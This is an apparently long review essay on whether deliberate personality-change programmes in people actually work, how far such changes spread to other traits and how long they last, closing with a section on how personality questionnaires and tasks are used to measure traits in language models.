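Except for some of Hudson's students, participants knew which change they were supposed to show. Someone who has spent three months trying to become more outgoing may rate herself higher because she expects to have changed, or because she thinks the researchers want her to have. And if people tend to sign up when they are especially unhappy with themselves, many will feel better a few months later anyway, as patients often do after starting therapy at their worst.

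Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025), in *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, tested these possibilities in three studies of 2,094 people in total. They compared an online programme that encouraged people to improve themselves with one that encouraged them to accept themselves. In the second study they added a waiting list that ran for the full three months, which PEACH did not have. The table shows how far average scores moved on a five-point scale over those three months, calculated from the means in the paper's supplement.

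| Trait | Self-improvement | Self-acceptance | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Extraversion | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Agreeableness | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Openness | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.06 |

People on the waiting list changed about as much as people in either programme, and none of the differences was significant. The average change across the five traits was about 0.16 standard deviations with the self-improvement programme and 0.13 on the waiting list. The waiting-list figure is close to the 0.14 that Haehner and colleagues estimated for people who want to change but get no help. People in the self-acceptance programme also changed nearly as much as those in the self-improvement programme.

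In the third study, Krämer and colleagues compared three versions of a control group. Neuroticism fell from 3.26 to 3.10 in one and barely changed in another, going from 3.03 to 3.04. That second group also started out calmer, more extraverted and more conscientious than the other two. Krämer and colleagues suggest that advertising a study as a personality intervention attracts people who are likely to change, and leads them to expect change and report it.

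These results do not refute PEACH, in which the coached group changed more than the waiting list over the first month and friends noticed some of the improvement. PEACH also measured the one trait each person had chosen, while the averages in the table include everyone, whichever trait they cared about most, which could hide an effect on chosen traits. But people who know they will get a coach in four weeks may put off trying to change until then, which would make the coaching look more effective than it is. A trial with PEACH's daily coaching and a three-month control group would help settle the question.

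Dropout is another reason for caution. Only 874 of the 1,523 people in the PEACH trial sent in at least one weekly report. In Hudson's 15-week study, 115 of 377 students provided data at the last time point, and the more conscientious students took part for longer. People who find a programme isn't working have little reason to keep answering questions about it, so the average change among those who remain is probably too high.

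Age may affect the results less than critics might expect. The samples in the studies that Haehner and colleagues reviewed had an average age of about 26, and many consisted of students. But Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) compared older and younger adults directly in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*. They had expected a difference, but they report in their summary of the study that both groups became more emotionally stable and extraverted, by such similar amounts that the lines on their graph are hard to tell apart.

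Researchers in the field have become more cautious about their evidence since the first trials. *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions*, a recent preprint, describes the effects as small and inconsistent. Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026) review the interventions in *Volitional Personality Development*. The 22 authors include Stieger, who led the PEACH trial, and Krämer, in whose study people on the waiting list changed as much as the treated groups. The team recommends trials with active controls, in which the comparison group also does something that could plausibly help, so that both groups have similar expectations. They also want ratings from other people, measures of actual behaviour and long follow-ups. They suggest that programmes might teach skills and flexible behaviour as well as trying to raise or lower a trait.

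Asselmann and colleagues also warn about pressure to conform. Hudson's results make that a practical concern, because they suggest that an employer could make staff more conscientious even if the staff didn't want to change or know that this was the aim. Hudson presents this as promising, and says schools and companies could ask people to make small changes that would make them better organised.

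## Whether the chosen trait moves alone in people

PEACH participants who wanted more of a trait reported more of it after three months with the smartphone coach. But a single score for a trait can't show whether every part of it rose, or what happened to the other four traits. Olaru and colleagues examined both questions in the 552 participants who repeated the personality test when the coaching ended. They focused on the three most popular goals, which were to become less neurotic (168 people), more conscientious (140) and more extraverted (110). They compared each of these groups with everyone working on a different trait.

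### Telling a change in a trait from a change in part of it

If extraversion is one thing that drives sociability, assertiveness and energy, then a rise in extraversion should raise all three, and should do most for the facet that depends on it most. Measurement invariance testing checks whether the scores fit this pattern. It treats each facet score as a sum:

facet score = intercept + loading × trait level + error

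The loading is how strongly the facet depends on the trait. The intercept is the expected facet score for someone whose trait level is zero. Olaru and colleagues set zero at the average starting level of the people working on the trait.

Researchers fit this model to all the test occasions together, then refit it under stricter rules. In the first fit, the loadings and intercepts can differ between occasions. In the second, the loadings must stay the same, so that sociability depends on extraversion as much after the coaching as before. In the third, the intercepts must stay the same too. Only a single change in the trait level can then explain the changes in all three average facet scores. If the trait rises by one unit, each facet must rise by its loading.

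Adding the last rule barely changes the model's fit if the facets have moved in proportion, but worsens it if one facet has moved by itself. Olaru and colleagues measured fit on an index where 1 is perfect, and took a drop of more than .002 as a sign of uneven change. They had tested this cut-off on simulated data, where it caught 73 per cent of the uneven changes they had built in and gave a false alarm in 3 per cent of the datasets that had none.

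A trait can fail this test even though the intervention worked. Olaru and colleagues cite a study in which cognitive training improved particular abilities. People did better on several reasoning tests, but a single gain in general intelligence could not explain how much they improved on each.

### Sociability rose and assertiveness did not

All three target traits failed the test. The fit dropped by .018 for extraversion, .013 for conscientiousness, and .003 for neuroticism, which was just past the cutoff. The table shows how many standard deviations each facet had moved among the people working on that trait.

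| Target trait | Facet | End of coaching | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More extraversion | Sociability | +0.89 | +1.00 |
| | Energy | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |
| | Assertiveness | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.15 (not significant) |
| More conscientiousness | Productiveness | +0.64 | +0.93 |
| | Organisation | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
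| Less neuroticism | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |

Extraversion shows why the model fits poorly. If its three facets had equal loadings, a rise in extraversion would raise each by the same amount. The best compromise is about 0.40, which is 0.49 too low for sociability, 0.20 too high for energy and 0.28 too high for assertiveness. In most trials, an average gain of 0.40 would count as a solid increase in extraversion. But someone who had signed up to speak up more in meetings would have benefited very little, because assertiveness rose by only about 0.12.

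Neuroticism comes closest to moving as a whole. All three of its facets fell, and the main irregularity is that anxiety fell furthest.

Olaru and colleagues suspect that people worked on the parts of a trait they cared about. In another study they cite, people who could pick only three goals preferred sociability to assertiveness and energy, and productiveness to organisation and responsibility. The extraversion group in PEACH was 63 per cent male and 59 per cent single, and Olaru and colleagues suggest that many of them may have hoped to find a partner. Sociability would help with that more obviously than energy would. But nobody asked participants which facets they wanted to change, so their explanation is a guess made after seeing the results.

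Regression to the mean might also explain why some facets changed more than others. People who score unusually low on one occasion tend to score closer to average on the next. The extraversion group started 1.11 standard deviations below the comparison group on sociability but only 0.40 below on assertiveness and on energy, and sociability rose the most, as regression would predict. But the conscientiousness group started 1.14 standard deviations below on responsibility, about as far as on productiveness (1.23) and further than on organisation (0.97), and responsibility was the only one of the three that didn't rise. Anxiety and emotional volatility started level with each other, yet anxiety fell more. So regression to the mean may have inflated the gain in sociability, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

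Olaru and colleagues also looked at single statements and found that, in some facets, answers changed on only some of them. The depression score fell because people agreed more that they stay optimistic after a setback and feel secure and comfortable with themselves. Their answers about feeling sad or depressed did not change significantly. For assertiveness, people agreed more that they have "an assertive personality", by 0.37 points on the five-point scale, but not with any of the facet's three other statements. They may have become assertive in some way that the questionnaire misses, or they may have adopted the label without much change in behaviour.

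Ratings by the participants' friends, relatives and partners are little help in judging whether the chosen trait moves alone. These raters noticed a modest change across all the people trying to increase a trait, but when their ratings were split by goal and facet, only one change was significant, a rise of 0.40 in the extraversion group's assertiveness between the start and the follow-up. Assertiveness was also the extraversion facet on which participants reported the least change. Nine facets and two later occasions make 18 comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about one of them should be significant by chance.

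The observers did not report a change in sociability, but this is weak evidence that none happened. Only 76 people in the extraversion group had observer ratings at the end of coaching, and 54 at the follow-up, on a short form with two statements per facet. Most of the observers also knew the participant very well. Olaru and colleagues point out that a close friend may dismiss three months of unusual behaviour as a phase, and may not be there when a shy person practises talking to strangers.

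### Changes in traits that people were not working on

Trait scores shifted somewhat even in the comparison groups, where nobody was trying to change the trait being measured. In seven of the nine facets, the four statements that make up the facet shifted by uneven amounts in these groups. Among people who were working on the trait, this happened in only four facets. Conscientiousness as a whole also failed this test of even change in its comparison group. Olaru and colleagues interpret these shifts as side effects of the coaching, since all participants did similar reflection and practice exercises whatever their goal.

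With a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, we would expect less than one failure by chance in the twelve tests (nine facets and three traits), so some unevenness is very probably real, though it may be small. A facet fails when its statements move by different amounts, which can happen even if its average hardly changes. The comparison groups were also two to four times as large as the groups they were compared with, and the same unevenness worsens the model's fit more in a larger group. The count of seven against four therefore does not show that the coaching changed untargeted facets more than targeted ones.

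The best candidate for a real side effect is the statement about feeling secure and comfortable with oneself. Agreement with it rose both among people trying to become less neurotic and in the comparison group. Olaru and colleagues conclude that the coaching made people more accepting of themselves whichever goal they had chosen. This is plausible because the programme has everyone keep a diary of things that went well.

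It is unclear whether the coaching caused any of these shifts. The trial's untreated group waited only four weeks, so Olaru and colleagues could not use it as a comparison for changes over three months. In the study by Krämer and colleagues, average scores on all five traits improved among people who spent three months on a waiting list without any programme. PEACH participants also chose their own goals, and most people who want to change one trait want to change others too. A person who picked extraversion and also worried less by the end may have been working on both.

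Dropout makes this harder to sort out, because only 36 per cent of the original participants took the test at the end. Olaru and colleagues compared the same people before and after, so the averages didn't shift just because different people were answering. But people whose lives were going well may have been more likely to stay, and a few good months can affect many answers at once. In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, students who reported feeling happier scored higher on extraversion (a correlation of .45), agreeableness (.39), conscientiousness (.21) and openness (.20), and lower on neuroticism (−.42). These correlations compare students at one point in time, so they make it plausible that a happy spell changes the scores but don't show that it does.

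A much larger trial had the control groups that PEACH lacked. *Can personality be deliberately changed* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,434 adults to eight weeks of online training in a character strength of their choice, a placebo activity or a waiting list. Compared with the waiting list, the trained group became more extraverted, more agreeable and less neurotic, although the training did not target any of these traits. The placebo group changed by similar amounts.

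I take this to be the best evidence on spillover in people, and it cuts both ways.

 

Because people were assigned to groups at random, we can conclude that taking part changed their scores on traits the programme did not target. But the change did not depend on what people practised, so it can't have come from one trait changing others. Any structured activity that people expect to improve them may have the same effect. Some strengths, such as kindness, also overlap with Big Five traits, so part of the change in the trained group may not have been spillover. The training raised people's momentary ratings of the strengths more than the placebo did, but their ratings of the strengths as lasting traits rose equally in both groups. People who knew the participants also saw no difference between the groups in how those lasting strengths changed.

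### Aiming at one facet and measuring another

Comparing two programmes that target different traits is a good way to cancel out such general effects, because only the difference between the groups then reflects the target.

In 2020 Stieger and others ran two studies of two-week coaching by text message, with 255 participants in total. Some participants worked on self-discipline, a facet of conscientiousness, and others on openness to action, the facet of openness that concerns trying new things. Olaru and colleagues report that the self-discipline group gained more in self-discipline than in openness to action, while the other group gained more in openness to action. Both differences remained two and six weeks later.

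A general boost from taking part can't produce that crossover, but regression to the mean can, because people again chose their own programme and each group started out low on the facet it chose. Participants also knew what they were supposed to be improving. The result shows that coaching can target a facet, but it doesn't rule out smaller gains elsewhere. The two facets were also fairly easy to separate, since conscientiousness and openness are among the least correlated of the Big Five.

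Kemmerly and Jayawickreme tested a harder pair of traits in a five-week programme, where 87 people worked on compassion, which is close to agreeableness, and 92 on conscientiousness. Both groups reported a short-term change in the trait they had chosen. These people had also picked their own group, and the researchers say they cannot rule out expectations or regression to the mean as explanations.

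Which traits change may depend as much on the kind of programme as on its target. Olaru and colleagues cite work by Massey-Abernathy and Robinson on two approaches. Five weeks of behavioural activation, in which people practise specific activities, raised facets of conscientiousness. Twelve weeks of coaching with feedback and monitoring changed four of the Big Five traits. Those four changes may not all be spillover, because the coaching targeted personality traits more generally.

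To measure spillover properly, researchers would need to randomise people among five programmes, one for each trait, and report how each programme changed all five traits. Five of the resulting 25 numbers would be intended changes and 20 would be spillover. PEACH's comparison groups combine several of these effects. The comparison group for conscientiousness, for example, mixes people who wanted to be more outgoing with people who wanted to worry less, so a rise in conscientiousness among the first could cancel a fall among the second.

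### Traits that change together over years

Without such a trial, psychologists can at least check whether people who change on one trait tend to change on others. *Correlated personality change across time and age* (Olaru and Allemand, 2021) used two long-running American surveys. MIDUS tested 3,250 adults up to three times over 18 years, and the Health and Retirement Study (HRS) tested 4,145 mostly older adults up to four times over 12 years. The table compares the correlation between each pair of traits at the first test with the correlation between their later changes.

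| Pair of traits | MIDUS, first test | MIDUS, 9-year change | HRS, first test | HRS, 8-year change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and openness | .62 | .81 | .68 | .89 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | .56 | .68 | .66 | .72 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .46 | .53 | .63 | .83 |
| Openness and agreeableness | .41 | .59 | .48 | .68 |
| Openness and conscientiousness | .40 | .53 | .58 | .76 |
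| Extraversion and conscientiousness | .35 | .46 | .59 | .70 |
| Neuroticism and openness | −.15 | −.15 | −.18 | −.11 |
| Neuroticism and extraversion | −.14 | −.18 | −.21 | −.18 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | −.12 | −.12 | −.17 | −.08 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | .04 | −.04 | −.03 | .00 |

People who became more conscientious than their peers also tended to become more agreeable, more open and more extraverted. A single underlying change could account for 61 per cent of the variation in how people changed on these four traits in MIDUS, and 76 per cent in HRS. Neuroticism changed largely separately. This pattern fits poorly with the two metatraits, because the four traits changed together although they belong to different metatraits, while neuroticism hardly changed with agreeableness and conscientiousness, with which it is supposed to form the stability metatrait.

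Other studies that Olaru and Allemand review found weaker links. In one with 14,886 people, changes in different traits over four years correlated at only .13 on average, partly because the researchers used raw scores without correcting for measurement error. Another followed 125 women for 40 years and found no significant correlations, though it was too small to rule out modest ones. In MIDUS, the average correlation between nine-year changes in the four favourable traits rose with age, from .41 at 25 to .76 at 65.

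None of this is spillover as trials define it. A change in one trait might cause a change in another, as when someone who starts to enjoy company goes out more and becomes more open to new experiences. An illness or a new job could also change several traits directly. Olaru and Allemand cannot tell these two explanations apart, and they also raise the possibility that people changed how they describe themselves.

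### How a flattering self-description ties traits together

Most people would rather be organised, kind, curious and lively than the opposite, so someone who finishes a coaching programme pleased with herself but otherwise unchanged might rate herself a little higher on every favourable statement. Her scores would then rise on four traits and fall on neuroticism, as if one change had spread through her whole personality.

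Olaru and Allemand simulated something like this. They gave two traits that had nothing to do with each other a shared ingredient, which could stand for self-flattery or for a real common cause, and allowed it to vary over time. If the ingredient supplies a share *s* of the variance in both scores and correlates at *a* between two tests, and if what is particular to each trait correlates at *b* between the tests, the changes in the two scores will correlate at:

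s(1 − a) ÷ [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

With *s* = .25, *a* = .60 and *b* = .80, changes in the two scores would correlate at .10 ÷ (.10 + .15), or .40. The scores would correlate at .25 on any one occasion. Allemand and others found averages close to these in middle-aged adults, .26 between traits and .37 between their changes over four years. So a fairly modest shared ingredient, a little less stable than the traits, is enough to make unrelated traits appear to change together.

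Flattery is less convincing as an explanation of the two American surveys. In HRS the four favourable traits correlated at .61 on average at the first test, so on this arithmetic flattery would have to account for 61 per cent of the variance, which is a large share. Flattery should also have pushed neuroticism down whenever the other traits went up, but neuroticism barely fell. The explanation might still work if people also tended to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts forward. Nearly all the adjectives in these surveys counted towards the trait, including "moody" and "nervous" for neuroticism, so people who agree with everything would score high on all five traits, which could hide the effect of flattery on neuroticism. But Olaru and Allemand cite one estimate that this habit accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variance in scores.

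The facet results from PEACH don't look like general self-flattery either. The conscientiousness group rated themselves as more organised but no more responsible, although being reliable is as appealing as being organised. It is harder to rule out that people's ratings reflected their expectations about the trait they were trying to change. Someone who signed up to become more sociable has a reason to see herself as more sociable, but no particular reason to see herself as more energetic.

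Researchers can try to remove self-flattery statistically. *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being* uses a model of the correlations among the Big Five to separate "halo", a person's favourable bias about themselves, from broader traits that the model treats as real. How well this works depends on the model's assumptions about which correlations are bias.

Another approach is to reword the questions so that it is harder to tell which answer makes a better impression. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* does this with Big Five statements. "Like order" became "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", and "Avoid contact with others" became "Feel at ease even with being alone". According to the paper's title, this reduces social desirability and separates the traits more clearly. But the new wording can also change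 what a statement measures. A person can like order and still be pleased when things aren't in order, and many sociable people are at ease alone.

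## How long changes in people last

Most trials stop measuring soon after the programme ends, so there is much less evidence on whether changes last than on whether they happen. The largest set of follow-ups comes from clinical treatment. Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies, about 50 of which tracked people well past the end of therapy, according to the University of Illinois' *Counseling, antidepressants change personality for the better, researchers find* (2017). The improvements persisted in those studies, for "well over a year" according to Roberts, and showed no sign of fading.

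Live Science reported that the later follow-ups came from observational studies, so they had no randomised comparison group. Patients were still less neurotic a year later, but those who had started therapy during a passing bad spell would have become less neurotic without it. Some patients also stay on medication or go back to a therapist, so the follow-ups partly measure the effect of continuing treatment.

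### Follow-ups of programmes that people chose

Haehner and colleagues ran a similar analysis for people who had set out to change a trait. They had not planned it when they registered their review, but enough of the studies had a follow-up to make it possible. The supplement to *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* gives the averages below, in standard deviations.

| Period and studies | Number of effects | Average change | 95% interval |
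|---|---|---|---|
| Start to end of programme, all studies | 26 | 0.22 | 0.005 to 0.43 |
| Start to end, only studies with a follow-up | 17 | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| Start to follow-up | 17 | 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.59 |

The average change had not faded by the follow-up, but there is little reason to think it had grown. Among the studies with a follow-up, the average rose only from 0.31 to 0.37, a small difference given how wide both intervals are. Comparing 0.37 with 0.22 overstates any further change after a programme ends, because more than half of that gap exists only because the studies with a follow-up had larger effects to begin with.

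The supplement does not give the length of the follow-ups. Of the studies it pools, PEACH tested people three months after the coaching ended, and the earlier trial of two-week coaching by text message tested them after two and six weeks. The result therefore probably covers weeks and months, not years.

A change can also last without the programme having caused it. In *What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?*, Krämer and colleagues tested people again three months after their three-month online programmes ended. In the second study, average extraversion in the self-improvement group rose from 2.78 to 2.90 during the programme and was 2.92 at the follow-up. In the self-acceptance group, it rose from 2.84 to 2.95 and then to 2.98. These gains lasted, but people on the waiting list had gained nearly as much in the first three months, so the programmes may have caused very little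 of the change.

### A year after eight weekly sessions

Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, followed people for longer. Their 165 participants were 80 younger adults (average age 28) and 85 older adults (average age 64), all of whom had passed a screening for depression and anxiety. They met in groups of five to twelve for eight weekly two-hour sessions. Between sessions they did daily exercises and could talk to a "training buddy". The first four sessions were meant to raise emotional stability and covered stress, attention and managing emotions. The last four were meant to raise extraversion and covered social skills, including practice with video feedback.

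Participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire before the first session, after four weeks, at the end, and three and twelve months later. All but one of these times, they also took an implicit association test, in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, words for oneself, such as "I", share a key with words such as "calm", while words for other people share the other key with words about anxiety. Another round swaps the pairings. Psychologists infer that someone who is faster when "I" and "calm" share a key associates herself with calmness, even if she would not describe herself that way. It is harder to give a hoped-for answer on this test than on a questionnaire.

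The table combines the averages for the two age groups. Scores range from 1 to 5 on the questionnaire and from −2 to 2 on the implicit test.

| Measure | Start | Week 4 | End | 3 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, questionnaire | 2.85 | 3.07 | 3.25 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| Extraversion, questionnaire | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 3.36 | 3.29 |
| Emotional stability, implicit test | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.28 | not measured | 0.35 |
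| Extraversion, implicit test | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.07 | not measured | −0.02 |

On the questionnaire, emotional stability rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation during the sessions and was just as high a year later. Extraversion rose by 0.19 points, but only 0.08 of that remained after twelve months. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for measurement error, similarly estimates that extraversion rose by 0.23 during the sessions and then fell by 0.01 a month, or 0.12 over the year. Küchler and colleagues describe the changes as largely robust over the twelve months. This is fair for emotional stability but overstates how well the change in extraversion lasted, since about half of the gain was lost.

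Extraversion also rose more in the first four weeks, before the sessions on social skills began (0.12 points), than in the four weeks devoted to it (0.07 points). The researchers had predicted that participants' weekly self-ratings of how talkative and outgoing they had been would rise faster in the second half, but they did not.

This could be spillover, since people who worry less may find company easier. But participants also met with strangers every week and were paired with a buddy from the first session, so they practised being sociable whatever the topic. Or people may have rated themselves more favourably after joining a self-improvement course, as the placebo group did in the large experiment on character strengths. The study can't separate these explanations, because everyone took the two halves in the same order.

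The analysis also doesn't show how much of the change the training caused. The researchers randomly assigned people to the training or a waiting list, but this analysis leaves out the waiting-list group. They compare the two groups in a separate publication, but only from before the training to its end. There is no untrained group to compare with for the twelve months after that.

The number of participants fell to 123 at three months and 100 at twelve, even though the researchers paid people up to €110 for completing every questionnaire. Those who stayed did not differ significantly from those who left. But with 100 people who stayed and 65 who left, a comparison has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Those who left could have been slipping back by a fair amount without the researchers noticing.

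The results on the implicit test differed from those on the questionnaire. Emotional stability, which lasted on the questionnaire, never clearly changed on the implicit test. Extraversion rose on the implicit test and stayed up, although it was fading on the questionnaire. This may be partly because the implicit test measured emotional stability less reliably (.70 to .76, against .89 to .95 for extraversion). Springer Nature Communities' *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* reports that a different study by one of the researchers did find a change in implicit emotional stability. The rise in implicit extraversion is also uncertain. Scores on such tests can drift towards zero as people get used to them, which could explain the move from −0.21 to −0.02.

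### Why a change might last, and what pulls people back

Most theories of lasting change start with people repeating a behaviour until it becomes a habit. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* describes a sequence in which they then carry the habit into other situations. A shy student might make herself speak once in every seminar. After a term she does it without planning to, and then finds herself speaking up at work.

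Küchler and colleagues add a change in self-image, which they think can happen in two ways. The student may reflect on what she has been doing and conclude that she is no longer shy, which should mainly change her answers on a questionnaire. If people also respond well when she speaks, she may come to associate herself with talking without thinking about it, which should show up on an implicit test. The researchers suggest that a change is more likely to last if self-image changes along with behaviour. That makes sense, because a student who thinks of herself as outgoing has a reason to accept the next invitation after the programme's reminders have stopped.

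The same process can also restore the old trait. Every evening she spends alone is practice at being quiet, and she has had years more of that practice. Her surroundings may matter as much. A new job or a move brings new expectations, with rewards for meeting them and penalties for failing to, but a coaching programme usually leaves a person's job and friends as they were. Friends who are used to her being quiet may keep treating her that way. People also tend to fit new experiences into their existing view of themselves, so she may dismiss a talkative month as an exception.

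The evidence for this account is patchy. In Küchler and colleagues' study, participants whose weekly emotional stability rose more also gained more on the trait questionnaire, as the account predicts. The study found no such link for extraversion, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. If new surroundings sustain new traits, major life events should also change personality in consistent ways. Four reviews of life events each found some effects, but these overlapped very little.

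Self-image can also change before a habit forms. Küchler and colleagues note that even one brief spell of more outgoing or calmer behaviour can temporarily raise people's ratings of their own traits. In an experiment on reflection, Küchler (2025) found that people described themselves differently after making comparisons, but their scores on implicit measures did not change (*Effects of Reflective Processes on Social Emotional Trait Development*). A higher questionnaire score at the end of a programme may therefore reflect a change in self-image, the last step in the theory, without the earlier steps that are supposed to make it last.

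Jackson and Wright (2024) reviewed the wider research in *The process and mechanisms of personality change* and called the evidence on mechanisms "mixed and inconclusive". They think small changes are possible, but that a completely different personality is hard to achieve.

### Fading in programmes for children

Much better evidence on fading comes from trials of educational programmes, where long follow-ups with a control group are more common. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) pooled 87 randomised trials of programmes for children and adolescents. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations when the programme ended, 0.21 after six to twelve months, and 0.07 after one to two years. The last figure is based on fewer results, but the studies with the longest follow-ups had started with larger effects than the others, so weaker programmes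 in those studies do not explain the drop.

Watts and colleagues also estimated how well the effect at the end of a programme predicts the later one:

effect after 6 to 12 months = 0.06 + 0.46 × effect at the end

A programme that raises a skill by 0.30 should have an effect of about 0.20 up to a year later. Some programmes did better, but the researchers could hardly predict which from the programme's length, the children's age or the skill taught. Of 199 effects larger than 0.20, only 37 had not shrunk within about a year.

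Many of these trials taught reading or mathematics, which are not personality traits. But 46 per cent of the outcomes were social and emotional, such as behaviour problems and substance use. In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues compared social and emotional outcomes with cognitive ones in 86 trials with 56,662 participants. Over the first six to twelve months, effects of the same initial size faded about equally. After one to two years, social and emotional effects had, if anything, faded more.

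These results seem to conflict with the follow-ups in adults, where most changes held steady. Part of the reason may be that the two kinds of study measure different things. Educational trials measure the gap between the trained children and a control group, which can close because the control group catches up. Suppose a trained group rises from 3.0 to 3.3 and stays there, and the control group makes the same rise a year later. Comparing the two groups would then show no remaining effect, even though the trained group kept its gains. Nearly all the follow-ups of adult personality programmes tracked only the trained group, and by that measure the change would count as lasting.

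Adults who choose a trait to work on may also keep their gains better than children whose school enrolled them in a programme. To test this, researchers would have to keep a control group for much longer than three months. There is almost no evidence on healthy volunteers past twelve months, even from studies without a control group.

Such a trial would have to be large. A programme might raise a trait by 0.30 standard deviations more than the control condition, with half of that difference remaining after two years. To detect the remaining difference reliably, researchers would need about 700 people in each group at the final test. With the dropout that Küchler and colleagues had, they would need to start with nearly 1,200 in each. Few people would agree to spend two years on a waiting list, so the trial would probably need an active control group.

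Ratings by friends and relatives would be more useful after two years than after three months. A friend who has seen someone turn down invitations for years, and then accept them for two, has much better grounds for saying that she has changed. PEACH collected its last such ratings three months after the coaching, and Küchler and colleagues relied on participants' own answers and reaction times.

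## What a personality score tells us about a language model

Researchers can give a language model the same personality questionnaires they give people, and repeat them thousands of times without participants dropping out. They disagree about what the scores mean. If the scores show only how a model fills in questionnaires, an experiment that raises a model's conscientiousness score may have changed nothing about how it works.

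### Three forms of test

In a questionnaire, the model rates how well a statement describes it. In a multiple-choice situation, the model reads a description of a scene and picks one of a few possible responses. In an open-ended situation, the model writes its own reply, and a judge (a person or another language model) rates how strongly the reply shows the trait. The questionnaire item below comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), and the other two are invented examples on the same theme.

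| Form | What the model receives | What counts as its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire item | "I value cooperation over competition", with a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate) | The number |
| Multiple-choice situation | You and a colleague have each drafted the same report, and your manager needs one version by noon. Do you (a) offer to merge the drafts, (b) send yours first, (c) let your colleague's go forward or (d) ask the manager to choose? | The letter, with (a) and (c) counting as more cooperative |
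| Open-ended situation | The same scene, followed by "What do you do?" | A judge's rating of the reply, for example from 1 to 5 |

A model can answer a questionnaire without writing anything. Serapio-García and colleagues compared how likely the model was to continue the text with each number on the scale, and took the most likely number as its answer. The alternative is to have the model answer many times and average the results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tried both methods on seven models and found that the results agreed almost perfectly. Both studies also used a separate conversation for each item so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

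Psychologists judge a questionnaire by how scores vary across many people, but a single model is only one test-taker. To create variation, Serapio-García and colleagues put a short biography before each item, such as one of a person who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale, so each model produced 1,250 sets of answers.

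### Scores that hold together

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4o, on two Big Five questionnaires of 300 and 44 items. If a score means anything, a model that scores high on extraversion on one questionnaire when given a particular biography should also score high on the other. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, failed this check. For the three Llama 2 base models, the correlation between the two questionnaires was about zero. It was between .59 and about .80 for the versions of these models that Meta had trained further to follow instructions, and .90 for GPT-4o. In the larger instruction-trained models, the scores also related to other tests much as they do in people, with higher agreeableness going with lower aggression, for example.

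The researchers then tried to change the scores with prompts that used 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "hardworking", at nine levels of strength up to "extremely". In the most responsive model, Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, the median score on the target trait differed by 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest levels. The untargeted traits stayed fairly steady. In a smaller model from the same family, the median openness score remained near 3 whichever other trait the prompt targeted, while conscientiousness and neuroticism moved somewhat more. So a prompt can change one trait without changing the others much, at least on a questionnaire.

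Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set agreeableness alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it also set the other four.

To check whether the scores reflected more than questionnaire answers, the researchers gave four models the same personality prompts and had them write social media posts. Separate software rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

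That comparison makes the models look better than it should. An instruction to be extremely talkative will both raise a model's extraversion score and make its posts chattier, so the researchers' instructions influenced both measures. The instructions also ranged evenly from one extreme to the other, whereas most people are near the middle, and a wider range produces a higher correlation. The .67 shows that these models follow a personality instruction consistently in two kinds of writing, but not that a model's score without such an instruction predicts what the model will do.

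### Scores that come apart from conduct

The best-known evidence against the scores comes from *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Big Five questionnaire, a self-control questionnaire and several tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model is told that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them, then decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer. Other tasks measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether it linked social groups with stereotyped words.

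Research on people suggests that some traits go with certain behaviours, such as extraversion with risk-taking. In the language models tested, only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction expected from the research on people, when chance would give 50 per cent. One model, Qwen3 235B, did clearly better than chance.

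This part of the study is less damaging than it looks. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, and its repeated runs differed only in the wording of a generic system prompt, the amount of randomness in the output, and chance. So they tested whether small variations in one model's self-description predict small variations in its choices. Even if the model had a perfectly stable trait, this analysis would find little.

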